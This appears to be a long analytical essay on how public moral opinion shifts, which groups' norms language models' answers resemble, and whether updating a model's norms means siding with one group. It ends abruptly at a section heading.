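Pollsters disagree even on the basic figures. In 2025, PRRI found that 49% of Republicans favoured same-sex marriage, up from 34% in 2015, while Gallup put the figure at 41% and falling. PRRI also found a gap of only 6 points between its youngest and oldest adults, compared with Gallup's 26. Wording may explain some of these differences. PRRI asks about "allowing same-sex couples to marry legally", while Gallup asks whether the law should treat such marriages as valid "with the same rights as traditional marriages". PRRI's much larger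 sample makes its figures for each group more precise, but the fall in Gallup's series is too large and sustained to be chance. PRRI's question about discrimination also shows a similar fall among Republicans, from 66% in 2022 to 52% in 2026. The reversal among Republicans is therefore probably real, though its size on marriage is uncertain.

### How an average moves

The average opinion in a society can shift because people change their minds or because the population changes. In the second process, called cohort replacement, older generations die and younger ones reach adulthood. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 46 think that an unmarried couple may share a room in their parents' house. Over ten years, 20 of the oldest residents die, 5 of whom accepted sharing, and 20 teenagers become adults, 16 of whom accept it. The number who accept sharing is now 46 − 5 + 16 = 57, a majority, although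 nobody in the town has changed their mind.

A poll would show the same rise if nobody had died and 11 people had been persuaded. The difference matters to anyone who wants to call the older view out of date, because nobody in the town has given it up. Of the 43 residents who still object, 39 already objected ten years earlier.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separated the effect of cohort replacement from that of change within generations. They used the General Social Survey, which has questioned new samples of Americans every year or two since the early 1970s. The share who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They estimated how this answer varied with year of birth and survey year. Multiplying the birth-year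 effect by the change in the population's average birth year gives the contribution of cohort replacement, and multiplying the survey-year effect by the number of years gives the contribution of change within generations. Over the whole period, cohort replacement added about 17 percentage points and change within generations about 27.

The balance changed over time. Between 1973 and 1991, replacement added 4.8 points, but existing generations became less accepting by 4.6, so overall opinion hardly moved. Between 2002 and 2018, both processes raised acceptance, and changed minds accounted for almost four-fifths of the rise. The method can't show why people changed. A person's age follows from their birth year and the survey year, so the effect of growing older can't be separated from the effect of living through changing times.

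Gay rights may be an unusual case. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, examined 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020 and found that most opinions changed little. For each question, they compared a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from birth year alone with one that also lets each generation's answers change over time. For American views of homosexuality, the first model had about two-thirds of the second's explanatory power. This doesn't contradict Kranjac and Wagmiller, because the two-thirds figure measures how well birth year predicts people's answers, while Kranjac and Wagmiller broke down the change in the average answer.

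Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also asked people in each country how hard others there would find it to discuss each question. Opinions on the subjects rated harder to discuss, which in most countries included abortion and euthanasia, tended to change more through cohort replacement, although the effect was modest. If that holds for family and sexual norms generally, many people on the shrinking side of a dispute will keep their view for life and will use language models for decades.

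### Six candidates for one question

The candidates for the current norm lead to different answers to Gallup's question about changing one's gender. The national majority says that it is morally wrong, by 57% to 38%. Treating this as the norm assumes that the whole country is the relevant population and that a modest majority can speak for it. It also relies heavily on one wording of the question. PRRI found in 2025 that 71% of Americans agreed that transgender people "deserve the same rights and protections as other Americans". If both figures are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans think both that changing one's gender is wrong and that people who do it deserve equal rights. A model that had learned only the 57% figure could easily misjudge how these people want others to behave.

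Most adults under 35 disagree with the majority, with 57% calling it acceptable and 36% calling it wrong. Someone who treats their view as the current norm assumes either that it will spread or that a generation's view is better because it is newer.

Opinion has moved away from the view of the young. Acceptance has fallen from 46% to 38% since Gallup first asked in 2021, and it has fallen in every party group: from 67% to 60% among Democrats, from 48% to 42% among independents and from 22% to 5% among Republicans. Anyone who uses the trend to identify the norm has to choose when it starts. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* covers a quarter of a century and reports that opinion on every issue had become more liberal or shown no significant change. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* covers the year to May 2026 and reports significant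 falls on five of 20 issues, including birth control and having a baby outside marriage. A trend also shows how opinion is changing, which can differ from what most people think now. If support for a practice has doubled from 10% to 20%, most people still reject it.

American law mostly leaves adults free to change their gender. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that employers may not dismiss people for being transgender, and in 2025 it allowed Tennessee to ban some medical treatments for minors. The law is public and dated, but law and morality often differ, so Gallup had good reason to tell people to answer regardless of what they thought should be legal. For example, adultery is legal in most states, though 89% of Americans call it morally wrong.

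Professional usage is closer to the view of the young. The American Psychiatric Association has stated in its diagnostic manual since 2013 that gender nonconformity is not in itself a mental disorder, and the Associated Press tells its journalists to use the name a transgender person lives by. Professionals may well know more than the public about the people concerned, but following their usage on the moral question assumes that this knowledge settles it. It also favours college graduates, 51% of whom find changing one's gender acceptable, compared with 26% of people who never went beyond high school. Graduates are probably overrepresented in training text too, so a model may pick up their usage.

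The last candidate is the local rule. An evangelical congregation would probably disapprove, since 64% of evangelical Protestants told Pew that wider acceptance of transgender people was a change for the worse. A group of Democrats would probably approve. Opinion can also vary by place. In PRRI's state figures on same-sex marriage, support ranges from 47% in Mississippi to 85% in Massachusetts.

Bicchieri's definition favours the local rule, because the expectations that sustain a norm come mostly from the people one deals with. Applying that rule requires knowing which community the user belongs to and assuming that the user wants to fit in. Not all users do. Among Democrats, 31% think that changing one's gender is wrong, and a teenager in the evangelical congregation may be asking a chatbot because she can't accept what everyone around her believes.

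A developer doesn't need to choose among the six if the model is only describing them, since it can report each one and name its population. Giving a verdict or setting a default does require choosing, and the word "current" doesn't specify which one to choose.

### Why the young may not be the future

Anyone who treats young people's views as the coming norm is making a forecast. In the imaginary town, that forecast is correct only if the 20 new adults keep their opinions and the next 20 hold similar ones, and either condition can fail.

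The second one failed for PRRI's question about anti-discrimination laws. In 2015, 80% of adults under 30 supported such laws, compared with 71% of all adults, so a forecaster might have expected national support to move towards 80%. It reached 80% in 2022 but was down to 68% by 2026. The under-30s of 2025, most of whom had been children in 2015, were less supportive than the under-30s before them. Much of the drop was among young Republicans, whose support fell from 74% to 50%.

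The first condition failed between 1973 and 1991. Kranjac and Wagmiller found that existing generations became less accepting of same-sex relationships over that period. Young people can also be too divided to have a single view to forecast from. Between 2015 and 2025, PRRI recorded support for same-sex marriage rising from 80% to 87% among Democrats under 30 and falling from 75% to 64% among independents of the same age. In many countries, religious families also have more children than secular ones, so the next generation may grow up in more religious homes than the views of today's young adults would suggest.

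The forecast has often been right. Over the full period to 2018, newer generations were more accepting of same-sex relationships than older ones, and the country moved their way. But anyone who took the young view to be the current norm in 1990 would have been wrong. In 2013, Pew Research Center's *Changing Minds* attributed much of the rise in support for same-sex marriage to the arrival of the Millennial generation. It also found that 14% of Americans said they had changed their own minds in favour, which nobody could have predicted from the age gap in an earlier poll.

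### What people think other people think

All these surveys record people's own opinions, but norms also depend on what people believe about one another. The Oregon landlords' mistake about their fellow landlords was not unusual. In *Misperceptions About Others* (2022), Leonardo Bursztyn and David Yang reviewed dozens of studies and found that people misjudge others in many areas of life. The errors usually leaned in one direction and were larger when people judged a group other than their own. Hubert O'Gorman's *Pluralistic Ignorance and White Estimates of White Support for Racial Segregation* (1975) reported that in the late 1960s, white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people favoured segregation.

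Members of each party also misjudge the other. *The Perception Gap* (More in Common, 2019) reported that Democrats and Republicans thought about 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30%. People who followed the news most closely were among the least accurate. A Democrat could make this mistake about abortion by assuming that the typical Republican wants a total ban, when 18% of Republicans in YouGov's poll (2026) and 26% in Gallup's think abortion should always be illegal.

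Some of the error may come from how people handle percentages, since they tend to guess near the middle when unsure. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average guess was between 37% and 43%. A tendency to guess near the middle can't fully explain this error, because the average guesses were below 50%.

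Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suggest that people rarely talk about sensitive subjects and so learn little about what others believe. The parents with the spare room may be in this position. Suppose most couples on their street would happily let a daughter and her boyfriend share, but each makes up two beds for fear of shocking the neighbours. A developer who changed the sleeping arrangements the model plans to match a poll of the residents' opinions would move it away from the rule the residents follow.

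## Whose norms do language models express now?

Researchers have tried for several years to work out which groups in a divided society a model's answers resemble. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from Pew survey questions and used it to compare models' answers with those of American groups. Models trained only on text answered most like lower-income and moderate Americans, while models that OpenAI had adjusted with human feedback answered more like liberal, educated and well-off Americans.

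Later studies cover newer models and more natural requests. Most of the American studies still find that models lean left, but how far they lean varies greatly with the model and the method.

### Age and income

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with 100 American annotators on 400 rules of thumb about everyday conduct, drawn from advice columns, online confessions and short stories. Annotators and models estimated how many people would agree with each rule, choosing from five options that ran from under 1% to over 90%. The researchers numbered the options 0 to 4, took the most common answer in each group of annotators, and measured how far the model's answer was from it. If annotators under 30 mostly chose "75–90%" and the model chose "50%", the distance was 1.

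Nine of the models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children, though these may largely be the same young people. The evidence is mixed for the paper's conclusion that models are also closer to people with higher incomes. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, while Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were closest to those earning under $30,000. There were only 100 annotators, so each group was small.

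The question asked for a description of public opinion, so a close match means that the model's estimate resembles young people's estimates, not that the model shares their morals. The result is still indirect evidence about values, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, and young people's estimates may partly reflect their own views.

### Political lean in the United States

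Many studies measure a model's political lean with a questionnaire. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, for example, describes giving chatbots the Political Compass Test, a quiz that places people on two political dimensions. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models available only through a company's own service scored as much more culturally progressive than models anyone can download. They concluded that a single left–right scale is not enough. Quizzes are easy to score, but few people ask a chatbot to tick "agree" or "disagree", and a model that ticks "agree" may write a balanced essay on the same subject.

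In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on "Christian values and conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and gave both sides in the rest.

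The test measures which arguments a user sees, not whether a model that presents both sides then favours one of them. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus, so leaving them out may be accurate rather than biased. That is a fair point about factual disputes, but it does not explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty. Most Americans support the death penalty, and science cannot settle whether it is right.

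Another approach is to ask users. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven, though Republicans rated it as stronger. Democrats had little partisan reason to report a left slant, so their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the result as Republican grievance.

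Raters judge slant against their own idea of the middle, and Hall accepts that a correct answer may look biased. After OpenAI responded to the study, the researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they had measured how answers look to users, not what companies intend. A company could therefore aim to be neutral and still do badly on this measure.

### The same models on a Swedish scale

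Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models shortly before Sweden's election in September 2026. They took 107 policy proposals, mostly from online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. For each combination, they wrote a neutral request, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea, which came to 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model graded the texts from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). They measured a model's position on a proposal by averaging its grades on the neutral requests. They then calculated the average gap between each model and each of the eight parties in parliament, using the 97 proposals on which they knew every party's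 position.

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but only narrowly. Claude was on average 1.48 points from the Social Democrats and 1.60 from the Moderates, the main centre-right party. No difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign of moderation in every model except Grok.

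The scoring method makes balanced models appear closer to parties with milder positions, whichever side those parties are on. The researchers coded each party's position as 1 or 2 points for or against a proposal, and never as 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every proposal would score 0 throughout, so it would be 1 point from a party that always agreed or disagreed mildly and 2 points from a party that always did so completely. This affects OpenAI's model most, because it wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals.

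The wording of the neutral requests also favored support. In the paper's example, the proposal that Sweden should adopt the euro becomes a request for an essay on why it should. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals, although these included leaving the European Union and both raising and lowering taxes. Excluding Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, two proposals that usually appeal to opposing groups. To some extent, the models argued for whatever proposal they received.

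Grok's answers are harder to explain that way. Its scores of −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on the repeal were both in the conservative direction. Its answers also favoured requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, at +1.22, while the other models averaged about zero.

A model can also be close to a party overall but disagree with it about a particular norm. For example, most of the models tended to support a third legal gender, which the Social Democrats completely oppose. The researchers had not yet finished checking the grading model against human coders, so small differences in these scores deserve little weight.

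A Danish study found clearer preferences by asking chatbots whom to vote for. Unlike a request for an essay on wolf hunting, this question pushes a model to name a party. Stephanie Brandl reports in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties. On a questionnaire from Denmark's 2022 election, the models' answers were centrist or left of centre.

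### Religion

Religion may matter more than political party to the parents with the spare room. Two 2026 studies by a consortium that includes several religious universities examine how models treat religion.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models responded to a simulated user who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The study covered 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism, and all 182 possible moves between them. A grading model rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). A model that treated a religion evenly would encourage people to join it about as much as to leave it.

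On average, the models were more encouraging about joining Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í faith than about leaving them. They were more encouraging about leaving atheism, agnosticism or the Jehovah's Witnesses than about joining them. The odds that a model would encourage leaving were about twice as high for atheism as for Catholicism. This counts against the idea that models simply favour secular views, although the models differed widely. Grok 4.20, for instance, favoured atheism and agnosticism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older DeepSeek model leaned against them. Claude models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while the other companies' models tended to encourage it.

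Unequal treatment may be justified. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report high psychological costs of leaving. A careful friend might give the same warning, and Israelsen and colleagues don't claim that every asymmetry is a bias. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whose view of conversion the models' answers match.

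Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, studied whether models bring up religion by default, when the user hasn't. They asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. An answer passed if it mentioned any religion, religious leader or religious practice, including meditation. Only about 8% passed. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, the average response was that an answer to questions like these would "maybe" refer to religion.

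The 8% figure comes from 150 questions that the researchers selected from an initial 343 because they showed the greatest mismatch between the models and the survey, so it does not estimate how often models mention religion in general. The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, which may differ from what they want from a chatbot. Some omissions are also easy to defend. GPT-5.4, for example, lost the point on a question about the age of the universe because it answered 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation. Wingate and colleagues say that models mention religion more readily in abstract discussions than in practical ones such as grief, but they report the opposite for grief in their results section.

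The more religious respondents were, the more references to religion they expected. A model that rarely mentions religion therefore behaves more as secular users expect, even without judging religion. If the mother in the spare-room example asks how to keep the peace over the weekend, such a model is more likely to suggest a frank conversation than a talk with her priest. But many models encouraged atheists who were drawn to a religion, so a model's advice can favor religion even when its default is secular.

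### Asking for both sides

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests of political bias in autumn 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of opposite requests. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens health care, and the other is to argue that the law weakens it. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses either request. The test has 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*.

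Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer Claude models have scored 95% and 96%, according to TokenFeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially, it promises*. The test measures neutrality of treatment fairly directly, but it doesn't measure what a model does when the user takes no side. A model that writes two equally good essays on request may still leave out one side's arguments when someone asks about the law.

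The scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading 250 prompts with GPT-5. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply was polite but didn't do the task. More broadly, Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised 19% of far-left content but 2% of far-right content. Grading an essay is a different task, but similar errors there would distort several of the studies above.

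OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes the company's test, which used 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn partly from American party platforms, with five versions per topic ranging from liberal to conservative. It reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 generally stayed neutral on balanced or mildly slanted prompts, but emotionally charged ones sometimes drew personal opinions, one-sided framing or heightened rhetoric. Strongly liberal prompts had this effect more than strongly conservative ones.

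That last result could mean the model leans left, or it could mean the model goes along more readily with liberal users. OpenAI also wrote the standard, designed the test and sells the model. The results are still useful, but outside tests with different methods have been less favourable.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares three companies across four of the tests.

| Test | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Source |
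|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant that American users perceived, 2025 | Strongest left slant | Indistinguishable from neutral | Second-strongest left slant | Harrison |
| Even-handedness on paired prompts, 2025 | 89% | 97% | 96% | Fortune |
| Answers with only left-leaning arguments, 2026 | 80% | 7% | 40% | The Decoder |
| Swedish proposals with mostly neutral texts, 2026 | 77 of 107 | 43 of 107 | 9 of 107 | Bruinsma and colleagues |

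OpenAI's models were the most one-sided in the Washington Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. The tests differed in model version, language, task and grading method, so the results don't show which difference mattered most. The version alone could matter a great deal. American users saw xAI's models as clearly left-leaning in 2025, but a year later a newer Grok, tested in Swedish, took conservative positions on gender and migration.

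A model's apparent political lean also depends on the country whose parties it is compared with. Bruinsma and colleagues adapted their method from an American study, in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Swedish politics is further left overall, so text that looks left-wing in the United States looks moderate in Sweden. This is plausible, since public health care divides American parties far more than Swedish ones. The number of parties may also contribute. With only two parties, even a slight lean places a model closer to one of them, whereas with eight, several can be at similar distances.

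Changing the answer format can change a model's answer to the same question. When Galarnyk and colleagues added a description of each answer option, the average distance between the smallest Llama model's answers and the annotators' rose from about 0.8 to about 2.5 on their four-point scale. Forced choice also rules out a balanced reply, which is often what a model would write in its own words. Free text allows balanced replies, but an average stance near zero may mean either that every text was balanced or that half were for and half against.

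The tests also measure different things. Quizzes and requests for voting advice test a model's verdicts, while the Washington Post recorded arguments and Hall and his colleagues recorded impressions. Wingate and colleagues come closest to testing a default, but they used questions that people recognise as moral or personal. None of these studies involved a request for something like a plan of who sleeps where. They also mostly used single requests with no earlier conversation, and Chalmers University of Technology notes that a user's history may change the answers.

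### Where a lean could come from

One proposed cause is the training text. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study by Ceron and colleagues, who ran a left–right classifier over English training data and found that most of the political content leaned left. That fits the American results, and it might explain why even Gab's model leans left, if Gab built it on someone else's model, as is common. But finding a lean in both the text and the answers doesn't prove that one caused the other. A stronger test would be to train the same model on text with different political balances and compare the results, but that is expensive.

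The norms a model expresses may also come from the people who judge answers during its training. OpenAI surveyed 19 of its judges when it described its early method of training on human feedback in 2022. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Preference training can amplify a narrow majority among such judges, although in Bhatia and colleagues' tests, ordinary preference data usually changed models' stances only a little.

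A political lean can also appear without partisan judges. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, and the models also tended to prefer left-leaning political statements. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from which true statements the datasets included or from something the models had already learned.

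Israelsen and colleagues suspect that later training shapes how models treat religions, because models from different companies disagree so much. Differences between models, including how each treats particular religions, accounted for about 36% of the variation in scores. This is weak evidence about the cause, since companies also train on different text. Comparing one model before and after each training stage would be more informative.

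Developers' choices are the most directly tested influence on a model's political lean. When Hall and his colleagues told models to take a neutral stance, users rated the answers as less slanted. Mind Matters (2024) describes an experiment in which the researcher David Rozado moved a model to a chosen political position with a small amount of custom training data and modest computing power. These experiments show that a developer can easily change a model's lean, but not that any company produced its model's present lean on purpose.

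Grok is the most likely case of deliberate steering. In the Washington Post's test, it gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Elon Musk's public views, though it leaned left on many other topics. The Decoder infers that somebody intervened. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, notes that Musk has said he wants the model closer to his own politics. The Swedish results make an accident less likely, because Grok gave the conservative answer to two gender proposals with opposite wording. Still, both inferences rest on Grok's answers and Musk's statements, not on any record of how xAI trained it.

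## Does updating a model's norms mean siding with one group?

A developer can shift a model's political lean with a small amount of extra training. In a divided society, however, there may be no neutral direction in which to shift it. This objection to updating has four premises:

1. Sizeable groups in the society disagree about the norm.
2. An update on that norm changes the model's verdicts or defaults.
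3. Any such change brings the model nearer to one group and takes it further from another.
4. Bringing a model nearer to one group and further from another is taking the first group's side.

If all four are true, every update on a contested norm takes a side.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true of contested norms by definition, but many norms that go out of date are not contested. Premise 2 is false when an update corrects only the model's description of what people believe.

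Premise 3 is a claim about distance, and it has exceptions. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how readily people would give an unmarried couple one room, with strict families at 3 and relaxed families at 8. A model that learned its defaults from old etiquette books might be at 1. Moving it to 3 would bring it closer to both groups. Once the model is between the groups, any move along the scale favours one of them. But a model can also change in ways the scale doesn't measure, such as by asking the mother what she prefers before it writes a sleeping plan. Many families on both sides would welcome that, though a very strict one might resent the suggestion that sharing was possible.

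Premise 4 depends on which sense of neutrality the critic means. A developer who retrains a model to make it better at programming, and finds that its room plans have become more relaxed, did not aim to help relaxed families. Foreseeing a side effect is different from intending it, so a developer's aim can be neutral even when an update moves the model towards one group.

Neutrality of effect is harder to preserve, because models can change what their users think. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. A sleeping plan contains no arguments, so it may have much less influence than either. A changed default could plausibly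 still affect a family norm, but nobody has measured this.

If neutrality means equal treatment, a change can move a model toward one group's view without siding with that group. Suppose a model warns parents who want two rooms about being controlling, but gives no matching warning to parents who allow one. Removing the warning moves the model closer to the strict parents' view, but it also makes the model's treatment of the two families more equal. So the critic's argument fails as a claim about unequal treatment and is strongest as a claim about effects.

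### Where a side can enter an update

When a developer trains a model on newer text, the result depends partly on who wrote that text. *Mind the Gap* (2021), an early case for regular updating, argued that models should keep up with current public perception. Its example was Black Lives Matter, which it said had gained wider public support. Pew found 67% support in June 2020 and 51% in 2023, and most Republicans did not support the movement even at the peak. A model that learned public opinion in mid-2020 would soon have been out of date, and it would have been closer to one party's views throughout.

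Newer text also contains more writing by language models. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a loop in which models learn from text that reflects people's norms, and people then accept, correct or reuse what the models write. A model trained on this year's text therefore picks up some of the habits of last year's models. Filtering out machine-written text would not fully solve the problem. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) argues that such text will change how people use language, so a model trained without it would fall behind those changes.

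Some developers may choose training text for the values it expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes this as a last resort when methods that take fewer resources fail to shift a model. The method places each document on a map of basic human values, keeps documents close to a target, and uses fewer of those that reinforce the unwanted values. Someone has to choose the target, which on a contested norm usually means choosing a side. Because the target is explicit, others can at least object to it.

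New preference judgements depend on whom the developer hires and what instructions they get. If stricter people replaced 20 of the 60 judges who preferred one room in the earlier example, the majority would reverse, and preference training could then amplify the new majority. *The Realignment Problem* warns that when companies revise their guidelines and have answers relabelled, the guidelines may be ambiguous and the annotators' interpretation may drift.

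*The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called TRACE, which compares existing preference data with a new written policy and realigns the model without fresh human labels. This shifts influence from the judges to whoever drafts the policy. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers mostly draw up such rules by working with legal and subject experts, adapting documents such as the UN's declaration of human rights, consulting the public, or following their own instincts. Tomašev and colleagues describe one public consultation after which the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the rules should be on a question that splits the public.

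Drafters can also leave a question to the model's judgement. Tomašev and colleagues expect judgement to handle changing circumstances better than fixed rules do. But if no rule mentions the spare room, the model's answer will depend on its training text and its judges, and will still reflect any lean toward one side in either.

### Editing norms instead of facts

Researchers have developed ways to change a single fact in a trained model, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Stanczak and colleagues consider these methods underexplored for norms. Ripa and Davies tried them on moral judgements in *CounterMoral* (2026). They used GPT-4 to help write 1,200 edits about specific actions, 300 for each of four ethical theories. One edit makes a model complete "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

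They compared five methods on GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019. Basic fine-tuning retrains one layer. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. ROME rewrites the part of one layer where the model appears to recall the subject. SERAC stores edits separately and sends relevant requests to a second model. IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt. The table gives average scores, where 1 means the model always produced the new judgement.

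| Method | Edited sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Four methods changed the target sentence almost every time, but the change often did not carry over to a paraphrase. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral reasoning may be spread more widely through a model than factual knowledge. The evidence for this is weak, because they also give a simpler explanation for ROME's low score. ROME ties each edit to the phrase that names the action, and the paraphrase removes that phrase.

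Unrelated judgements hardly changed, although Ripa and Davies consider their test of this limited. The edits replace only one or two words in a sentence, so a model that completes the sentence with "creativity" might still tell a student not to cheat. The new judgements are deliberately unusual, so the study doesn't test moving a model between positions that large groups hold. Whoever makes an edit chooses its direction, and *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), which also concerns editing ethical behaviour, mentions steering towards "beneficence or harm" in its subtitle.

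An update can also affect more settings than the developer intended. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that a model can learn behaviour that is right in one setting and carry it over to another where it is wrong. In its example, a model trained on research data gave inappropriate responses where privacy mattered. A model that learned relaxed room arrangements from young couples' holidays might similarly apply them to a weekend with strict parents.

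Continual training, in which a developer keeps training a model as new data arrives, has a related difficulty. Simplified, the training objective for preferences in *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, is to minimise

loss on new preferences + weight × departure from earlier behaviour

For a fact, the second term preserves knowledge that is still correct. For a contested norm, the weight also decides how much older judgements count against newer ones, and people may still hold both. The survey separates forgetting, where good behaviour degrades, from conflict, where two norms in force at the same time are incompatible. It finds that most methods address only forgetting and that no dedicated benchmark tests conflicts between norms.

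### Learning norms from people's reactions

A model could instead learn a community's norms during use, from how people respond to it. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, newcomers to a group of models often copied irrelevant quirks along with the group's hidden rule. To give copying a downside, the researchers then limited replies to 200 words and gave some group members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying. When the strongest model had to infer the rule, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

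The group in these experiments was also unanimous, which made the task easier than it would be in a divided society. If half the people a model meets disapprove of unmarried couples sharing and the other half don't mind, only the first half may react. The model would then learn the norm of those most willing to object. That norm could accurately describe which behaviour draws disapproval, but using it as a verdict or default would favour the people who complain.

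### Does leaving a model alone avoid taking sides?

Every way of updating a model's norms lets in somebody's preferences, but *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) argues that leaving them unchanged introduces a bias too. A model trained at one moment may preserve temporary norms after society has moved on, which the paper calls value lock-in. People may also repeat the model's wording in text that later models learn from, so an old model could hinder movements that try to change how people talk.

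Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930, is an extreme case. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Britain and America to predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or a current model. One item, adapted from a 1936 survey, was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. People who had used Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among those who had used the current model, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

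Most families today would not want Talkie's defaults in their letters and plans. Yakura and colleagues caution that such a model extrapolates from a partial and unevenly preserved written record, and can't establish what people in 1930 believed. A developer who freezes a model keeps the norms of whoever wrote the surviving text, which the whole society may never have shared.

The lock-in argument shows that leaving a model unchanged can have unequal effects. It is weaker when it treats social change as progress, since people who reject a newer norm will not agree that it is an improvement. A frozen model also does not always help conservatives. American acceptance of changing one's gender has fallen since 2021, so a model that still reflected 2021 opinion would now be more liberal than the public on this issue.

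If updating a model's norms and leaving them unchanged both have effects that favor one group, then those effects are not a special reason to avoid updating. A critic can reply that a developer is more responsible for a change it makes than for one it fails to make. That difference in responsibility matters for judging the developer's aims, but it doesn't change the plan users receive.

### A simulation of lagging assistants

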